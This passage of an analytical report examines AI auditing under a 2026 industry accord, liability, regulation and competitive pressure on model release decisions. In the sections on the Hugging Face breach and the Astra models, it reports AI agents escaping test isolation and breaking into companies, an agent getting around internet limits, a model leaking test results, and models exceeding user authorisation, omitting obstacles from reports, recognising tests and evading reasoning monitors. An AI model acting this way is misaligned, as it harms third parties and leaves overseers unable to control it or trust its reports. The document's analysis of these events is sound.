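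### Who chooses the auditor

In 2026 AI developers agreed to more outside scrutiny. In September Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a developer and can examine models before release. Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

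The Accord has four layers. Each company promises to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems found.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's safety controls and then assess them, or agree to leave the biggest risks out of its report. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so stricter rules on who may audit would probably bring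 her business. But the same gap weakened the Common Criteria, under which vendors chose their own laboratories.

| Assessor | Who chooses it | Who pays | What a developer can do if it dislikes the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria laboratory | The vendor | The vendor | Use another laboratory next time |
| Auditor under the Accord | The developer | Normally the developer | The Accord sets no rule |
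| METR, a non-profit that tests AI models | Both sides agree | Mainly METR's donors | Stop giving access |
| UK AI Security Institute | Both sides agree | The British government | Stop giving access |
| European Commission's AI Office | The Commission | The Commission | Go to court |
| Future of Life Institute | The institute | The institute | Refuse to answer questions |

METR does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, which removes one conflict of interest. METR and the British institute still need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Embedded evaluators can see far more than a laboratory that receives a finished product, but they too lose their access if the developer ends the arrangement.

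An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked can greatly affect what they report. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) compared factories that chose and paid their own auditors with factories whose auditors were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. Under the new system, they reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

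Pollution is much easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, and a second team could recheck the same chimney. No one has run such an experiment on AI auditors. Still, the result suggests that honest professionals are not enough if the company they inspect can replace them.

American lawmakers reached a similar conclusion about financial auditing after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. A 2002 law gave independent board committees the job of hiring, paying and overseeing auditors, banned auditors from selling many other services to the same client, and created a public body to inspect them. The Accord includes a similar board committee, but no ban on selling other services and no public inspector.

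The newsletter AI Central complains that the companies largely wrote the remedies for their own failures. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from a test in which OpenAI had deliberately switched off safety systems. The newsletter argues that audits and embedded evaluators don't deal with how a developer builds its test environments. That is too sweeping, because the Accord calls for companies to ensure that their models don't get into technical systems in unintended ways, and an auditor could examine the test environment under that provision. But the audit's scope would have to include the test environment, and the developer helps set the scope.

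AI Central also expects audits to favour large developers, as other compliance costs do. It claims that open-weight developers have no central organisation in which to embed an evaluator, which is true of volunteer projects but not of Meta, Alibaba and Mistral.

### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

Companies including OpenAI and Google face a growing number of wrongful-death claims from families who say that a chatbot encouraged a user's suicide, according to the Future of Life Institute. Because the people who died were users, there is some chance that the developer will lose business, since other users can hear of a case and leave, and parents can forbid the product.

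In December 2025, the estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced her son's delusions about her before he killed her and himself. She was not a party to the sale, so if the claim is right, no buying decision of hers could have protected her.

Much of the misuse that Bengio and colleagues describe also harms strangers. Criminals use AI to produce material for scams, fraud and blackmail, and to make sexual images of people without their consent. These harms are well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are. In these cases the developer's customer is the offender, who may be satisfied with the product.

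Safeguards that protect strangers can annoy good customers. Suppose a filter stops most requests for help with scams but also refuses one ordinary request in 200. Each year the filter prevents $20 million of fraud, but its mistaken refusals cost the developer $3 million in cancelled subscriptions. The people it protects can't reward the developer for money they didn't lose. If the developer expects to bear less than 15 per cent of the fraud losses, it earns more without the filter.

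Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks, showed them one another's reasons and let them revise their answers over three rounds. The experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and developers and governing bodies most responsible for acting. Saeri and colleagues call this mismatch a form of moral hazard, the idea Varian had applied to the banks.

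The panel estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that competition between developers or states will cause catastrophic harm within five years if nobody takes further precautions. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion of losses. The survey's estimates are averages of personal beliefs, and the researchers say they are not calibrated frequencies. The survey also groups users with other affected people, although only users can take their money elsewhere.

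Third parties are more likely to be compensated where the law already gives them a claim. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. American copyright law sets minimum damages for each work, so the authors didn't have to prove what each copy had cost them. A victim of an AI-written scam has no similar provision to rely on, and would usually have to show which model the criminal used and why its developer should be held responsible for the crime.

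### Whether safety sells

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that market forces, liability law and regulation all give developers reasons to be careful, but that competition can still lead them to invest too little in safety. Customers have little reason to pay for a safer model if they can't tell it is safer or if the added safety mainly protects others.

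Where the market falls short, companies would have to cooperate. Askell and colleagues thought this more likely when companies trust each other, gain a lot if all are careful and lose a lot if none are. They also thought it more likely when a careful company loses little if a rival cheats, and the rival gains little by cheating. An audit that rivals believe could help by giving each company a reason to trust the others and less fear of being careful alone.

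Safety is most likely to become a selling point with business buyers, since a bank whose chatbot invents an interest rate has to deal with the consequences. A market in assurance is growing to serve them. The American accountants' professional body and AIUC, a company that insures AI agents, now combine an established examination of a supplier's controls with technical tests of the agent itself. Desai says the testers repeat these tests every quarter, which suits AI models because they change often.

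Anthropic, which the institute's reviewers graded highest on safety, more than doubled its share of business spending on models between late 2023 and mid-2025, by Menlo's estimate. Buyers may have been rewarding safety, but Anthropic's models were also popular with programmers, and nobody has separated the two effects.

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Within days its Claude app became the top free app in Apple's American store. Some consumers evidently chose a company for its principles. But news coverage of the dispute gave them no information about how Anthropic tests its models, and a company can't count on similar publicity each time it delays a launch.

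DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's US App Store in January 2025 with a cheap and capable model. A few days later, researchers at Cisco reported that the model failed to block any of 50 harmful requests. Users can also prefer the riskier product. In August 2025 they persuaded OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, the model at issue in several wrongful-death claims.

Insurers could reward safety by charging careful companies less, as they do owners of buildings with sprinklers. So far the signs are mixed. The press reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. An insurer can't set a discount for safety without knowing roughly how often each kind of failure happens. One model may also serve thousands of insured companies, so insurers face the problem of many claims at once, which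 Anderson and Moore raised about Microsoft.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce risks to the public, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

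A voluntary code helps developers show that they comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to use independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is much like one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, including how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about 38 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its February 2026 rate. In September 2026 the governor signed two more bills that, according to AI Central, created the first state framework for independent AI audits.

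New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois addressed a narrower danger to users by banning AI therapy in August 2025.

The California and New York laws on frontier models address harm to strangers from disasters that could kill many people or cause enormous damage. But the state collects the fines, and neither law gives a new right to compensation to victims, who still depend on ordinary lawsuits. In Europe, victims will also have the Product Liability Directive.

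The most forceful American intervention of 2026 used federal export controls, not these state laws. In June the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 on national security grounds, within days of its public release. The administration lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Also in June, President Trump ordered a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. When officials were about to brief companies on it in August, the White House would not say whether the public would see it, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

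The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that neither the order nor the policy statement is a statute. Colorado replaced its broad AI law in May 2026, before a court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

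The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), one of the bill's sponsors published an outline on 19 November that would let stricter state laws stand. Industry groups want a single national rule, and their case is strongest for small firms that can't afford to follow 50 different ones. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects to a proposal to block state rules for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI" at a panel covered in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

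Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. They have promised to investigate AI companies, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what legislation will follow and that states may move faster.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the Accord as saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". For now, the Accord has deadlines but no penalties. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Their board committees also aim to meet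 by that January date.

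## What AI developers did under competition

Employees, journalists and the large AI developers themselves have revealed enough about some model release decisions made between 2023 and 2026 to compare them with software vendors' habits. A decision follows the ship-first pattern if the developer knew of a fault, or knew it hadn't finished looking for faults, and released the model anyway to beat a rival or meet a deadline, expecting to fix problems later.

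### Bing Chat and Bard

On 7 February 2023, ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Microsoft opened a test version of Bing Chat, a search chatbot that ran on an early form of GPT-4. Satya Nadella told an interviewer he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance.

Microsoft had some warning of trouble. It had tried out an earlier version of the chatbot in India, where a user complained on a Microsoft forum in November 2022 that it was rude. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into its search engine without more training.

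Within days of the release of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023, users published conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. It told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day. The company said that long conversations confused the model, and that the company could improve such a new kind of product only by letting people use it.

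In April 2023 the New York Times published parts of an email by Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive. He argued that the first company to launch would win in the long run, and that it would be a fatal error to worry about "things that can be fixed later". Microsoft gained little from launching early. Bing had about 3.4 per cent of the world's searches at the end of 2023, up less than one percentage point from before the launch.

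Google had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but let the public try it only in restricted demonstrations. In December 2022 its managers told staff that Google had more to lose than a start-up if its chatbot made things up, because people relied on Google for facts. Google nevertheless announced Bard, which ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, the day before Microsoft's launch. An advertisement for Bard contained a false claim about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day.

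Bloomberg reported that employees who tried Bard before its release called it a liar and asked Google not to launch it. According to the New York Times, two reviewers recommended against the launch, and their manager changed their document. She told the newspaper that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and that reviewers weren't supposed to decide whether a product should launch. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March, calling it an experiment.

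Google's decision is the better evidence that competition matters, because the company had held back similar technology for almost two years and changed its position after rivals launched theirs.

### Less time for tests

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023. It launched GPT-4o in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

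In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days for checks that had once taken months. A former GPT-4 tester said some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had automated many tests and made the process more efficient.

OpenAI's answer may be partly right. Suppose testers need two months on average to discover a dangerous ability, and have the same chance of finding it each day. They would then have a 95 per cent chance of finding it in six months but only an 11 per cent chance in a week. If automation made them ten times as fast, the chance in a week would rise to 69 per cent. But automation mainly speeds up checks for dangers that somebody has already thought of, so the gain may be much smaller for unexpected ones.

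Some developers also released models before publishing the documents that describe their safety tests.

| Model | Release | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | About three weeks later |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | About three weeks later |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | About six weeks later |

Google called the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental but offered it to everyone for free within days. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so did not need its own document. When a document is late, customers and outside researchers can't examine the test results while deciding whether to use the model, though the delay doesn't prove that the developer skipped the tests.

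### Safety rules that depend on rivals

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. On 15 April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that allows it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's.

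Anthropic's policy had included a similar provision since 2024, on the grounds that if a rival had already created a serious danger, Anthropic would add little to it by lowering its own safeguards.

That reasoning works best for misuse. Suppose a rival's unprotected model already helps 1,000 criminals a year. If OpenAI dropped its own safeguards, the total might rise only to 1,050, because most of the criminals using its model would otherwise have used the rival's. The argument is much weaker for models that escape their developers' control. If each of two developers runs a 2 per cent risk of that every year, the annual chance that at least one model escapes is about 4 per cent, nearly double the risk from one developer alone.

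To apply its clause, OpenAI must also know what safeguards its rivals use. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it removed its 2023 promise to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to study the most advanced models. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone.

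The new condition will seldom hold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The policy no longer requires Anthropic to stop, though it still can, and it did delay a model later in 2026.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its most capable models could carry out cyberattacks, on systems it believed it had isolated from the internet. AI agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, a Wall Street Journal article published in Hindustan Times, says OpenAI lost control of more than 1,200 agents, hundreds of which took part in the attack. Hugging Face detected the break-in about a week before OpenAI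 admitted responsibility on 21 July.

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), the executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report, according to a summary The Straits Times printed with the article.

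Better monitoring might have let OpenAI notice the attack before the victim did, though nobody has shown that it would have prevented it. Executives who wanted to launch on time also had less reason to weigh the harm from a break-in at Hugging Face, since another company would suffer it.

Another internal OpenAI model had already caused trouble by posting private test results on GitHub. Transformer points out that in May OpenAI publicly celebrated this model's success in mathematics without mentioning its misbehaviour, although the GitHub incident had probably already happened.

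Other developers then searched their own records. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists what they found:

- **Anthropic** reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations.
- **Meta** reported on 5 August that one of its models had broken into another company.
- **Google** said on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. It disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal asked.

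Besides being in a hurry, Anthropic and Meta had both worked with the same testing company, Irregular, and both blamed mistakes that left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic's researchers had at first taken the attack on Hugging Face as proof that their approach was safer.

### Models that developers held back

Developers sometimes delayed a release despite competition. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, which gave software maintainers time to patch the vulnerabilities the model had found. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post sceptical of Anthropic, Amodei later wrote on X that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead.

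OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August. In September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It called the pause a "real competitive cost" but gave no figure. By mid-November it had resumed training with internet access cut off.

In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) connects the decision with a wider push in the industry to slow down. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out seven weeks later, two days before Anthropic's initial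 public offering.

The newsletter writer Zvi reviews what OpenAI knew about GPT-6.2 Astra at its release in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaved as intended. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests was better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning.

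GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released that reached the High level for AI self-improvement. Under the 2025 framework, this meant a model as useful to each of OpenAI's researchers as a very good mid-career engineer. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet, and it published the bad results too, which few software vendors would have done. But OpenAI had given unreliable reporting as one reason for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, and the replacement's reporting was less reliable than that of the model already on sale.

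Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. It had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of learning from a huge body of text, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough. Dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were due to follow, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei presented these steps as experiments and did not promise to make them permanent.

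Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models. Tech Trenches describes a narrower pause, with some newer models held back until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve.

A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. By the formula in Gan's race model, it would cut a developer's chance of winning the prize from 33 to about 31 per cent. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay may now lose as much progress as a 12-week delay did then. But researchers can continue much of their other work while pretraining is delayed, so the loss is probably smaller.

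Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original schedule and can't check the new one. In the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Both companies kept selling new products throughout the autumn.

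| Date in 2026 | Decision to hold back or slow down | Product release or share sale |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development | |
| 22 September | | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training and cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| 26 October | Anthropic tells investors of its delay | |
| 9 November | | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 17 November | | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
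| 19 November | | Anthropic's shares start trading |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces the delay publicly | |

Anthropic raised $81 billion in the share sale. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei published his essay about the delay. Some of that rise probably came from index funds, which had to buy the stock that day. Still, investors evidently didn't regard the delay as a serious loss.

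### Calls to slow down, and doubts inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* blamed commercial incentives for a race to the bottom that could make AI's risks worse. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed that development should slow down, though their companies were racing at the time. OpenAI, for example, had just tried one of its models on a famous unsolved mathematical problem after seeing rumours that Anthropic had already solved it.

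Amodei still believes that competition can improve safety. In his follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice almost without fail, and he calls this a race to the top. The incentive is real because developers compete hard for a small number of researchers, who can judge safety work better than customers can. But he offers no figures, and new employees may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear.

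Zvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing to lead on safety, Anthropic also races to build more powerful AI and draws others into both races. He thinks Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

In November OpenAI proposed limits that all developers would share. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested basing them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text it hasn't seen, with lower scores for better predictions. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports the logarithms of perplexity he published, about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Models scoring below 0.8 showed powerful new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall from 0.99 to 0.7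 raises the probability that the model typically gives the correct next piece from about 37 to 50 per cent.

Under the proposal, no developer would go below an agreed score until it could monitor its models well enough. A number is easier to check than a promise to be careful, and Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they show competitors where the company stands. But the scores would be comparable only if developers measured their models on the same text, and someone would have to check the models they keep private.

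In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. They wrote that the company would rather never build superintelligence than have people lose control of the future. The statement does not commit OpenAI to stopping at a particular point.

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources. Some want to keep such models inside the company, and others want to stop training new ones. Several said they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

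OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may hold back even when doing so costs money. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that neither company had announced a general halt to releases. The sources are anonymous, and the article can't show how many of their colleagues disagree.

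A developer that kept a model private would lose sales but keep the research advantage of using it, so a developer worried about losing a race might accept this more readily than a pause in training. But customers, who reported most of the trouble with Bing Chat and GPT-4o, would not have access to the model.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic's measures are a step in the right direction but far too small. He thinks making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an early pause in AI research followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

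President Trump suggested that the executives had other motives for wanting to slow down. AI Central expects new rules to give large developers an advantage over smaller rivals. That may be one motive, though a company can benefit from a rule and still sincerely fear the technology.

### Which decisions fit the pattern

| Decision | Does it fit? | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Launching Bing Chat and Bard | Yes | Managers expected early users to see the products as experiments |
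| Shortening OpenAI's safety tests | Largely | Automation, and experience with earlier models |
| Publishing safety documents late | Partly | Slow paperwork after tests were complete |
| Continuing OpenAI's tests after the employees' warnings | Partly, as the harm came before release | Misplaced confidence that the test systems were isolated |
| Releasing GPT-6.2 Astra | Partly | A judgement that stronger safeguards made up for the known faults |
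| Restricting Mythos Preview | No | The high cost of running a large model, and publicity |
| Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra | No | Business customers would not want an agent that exceeds its authority |
| Delaying Anthropic's next model | No | Fear that someone would steal its weights |

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed the breach of Hugging Face, which fits the pattern of Microsoft's change of direction in 2002, after visible attacks had made poor security expensive. That pattern doesn't explain Anthropic's restriction of Mythos, which the company had already held back for months before the breach.

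Developers were also protecting themselves in several of these cases. If a thief copies a model's weights, its owner loses an asset worth billions of dollars, and if an agent exceeds its instructions, paying customers complain. Even a purely self-interested company would try to prevent both. The Mythos decision is stronger evidence of restraint for the sake of others, because many of the people whose computers it protected were not Anthropic's customers.

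The public record is also selective. Companies announce delays that make them look responsible, while the public usually learns of skipped tests only when employees talk to journalists. The record wouldn't include a developer that quietly abandoned a dangerous model, or one that released a model after shortening a test without outsiders finding out.
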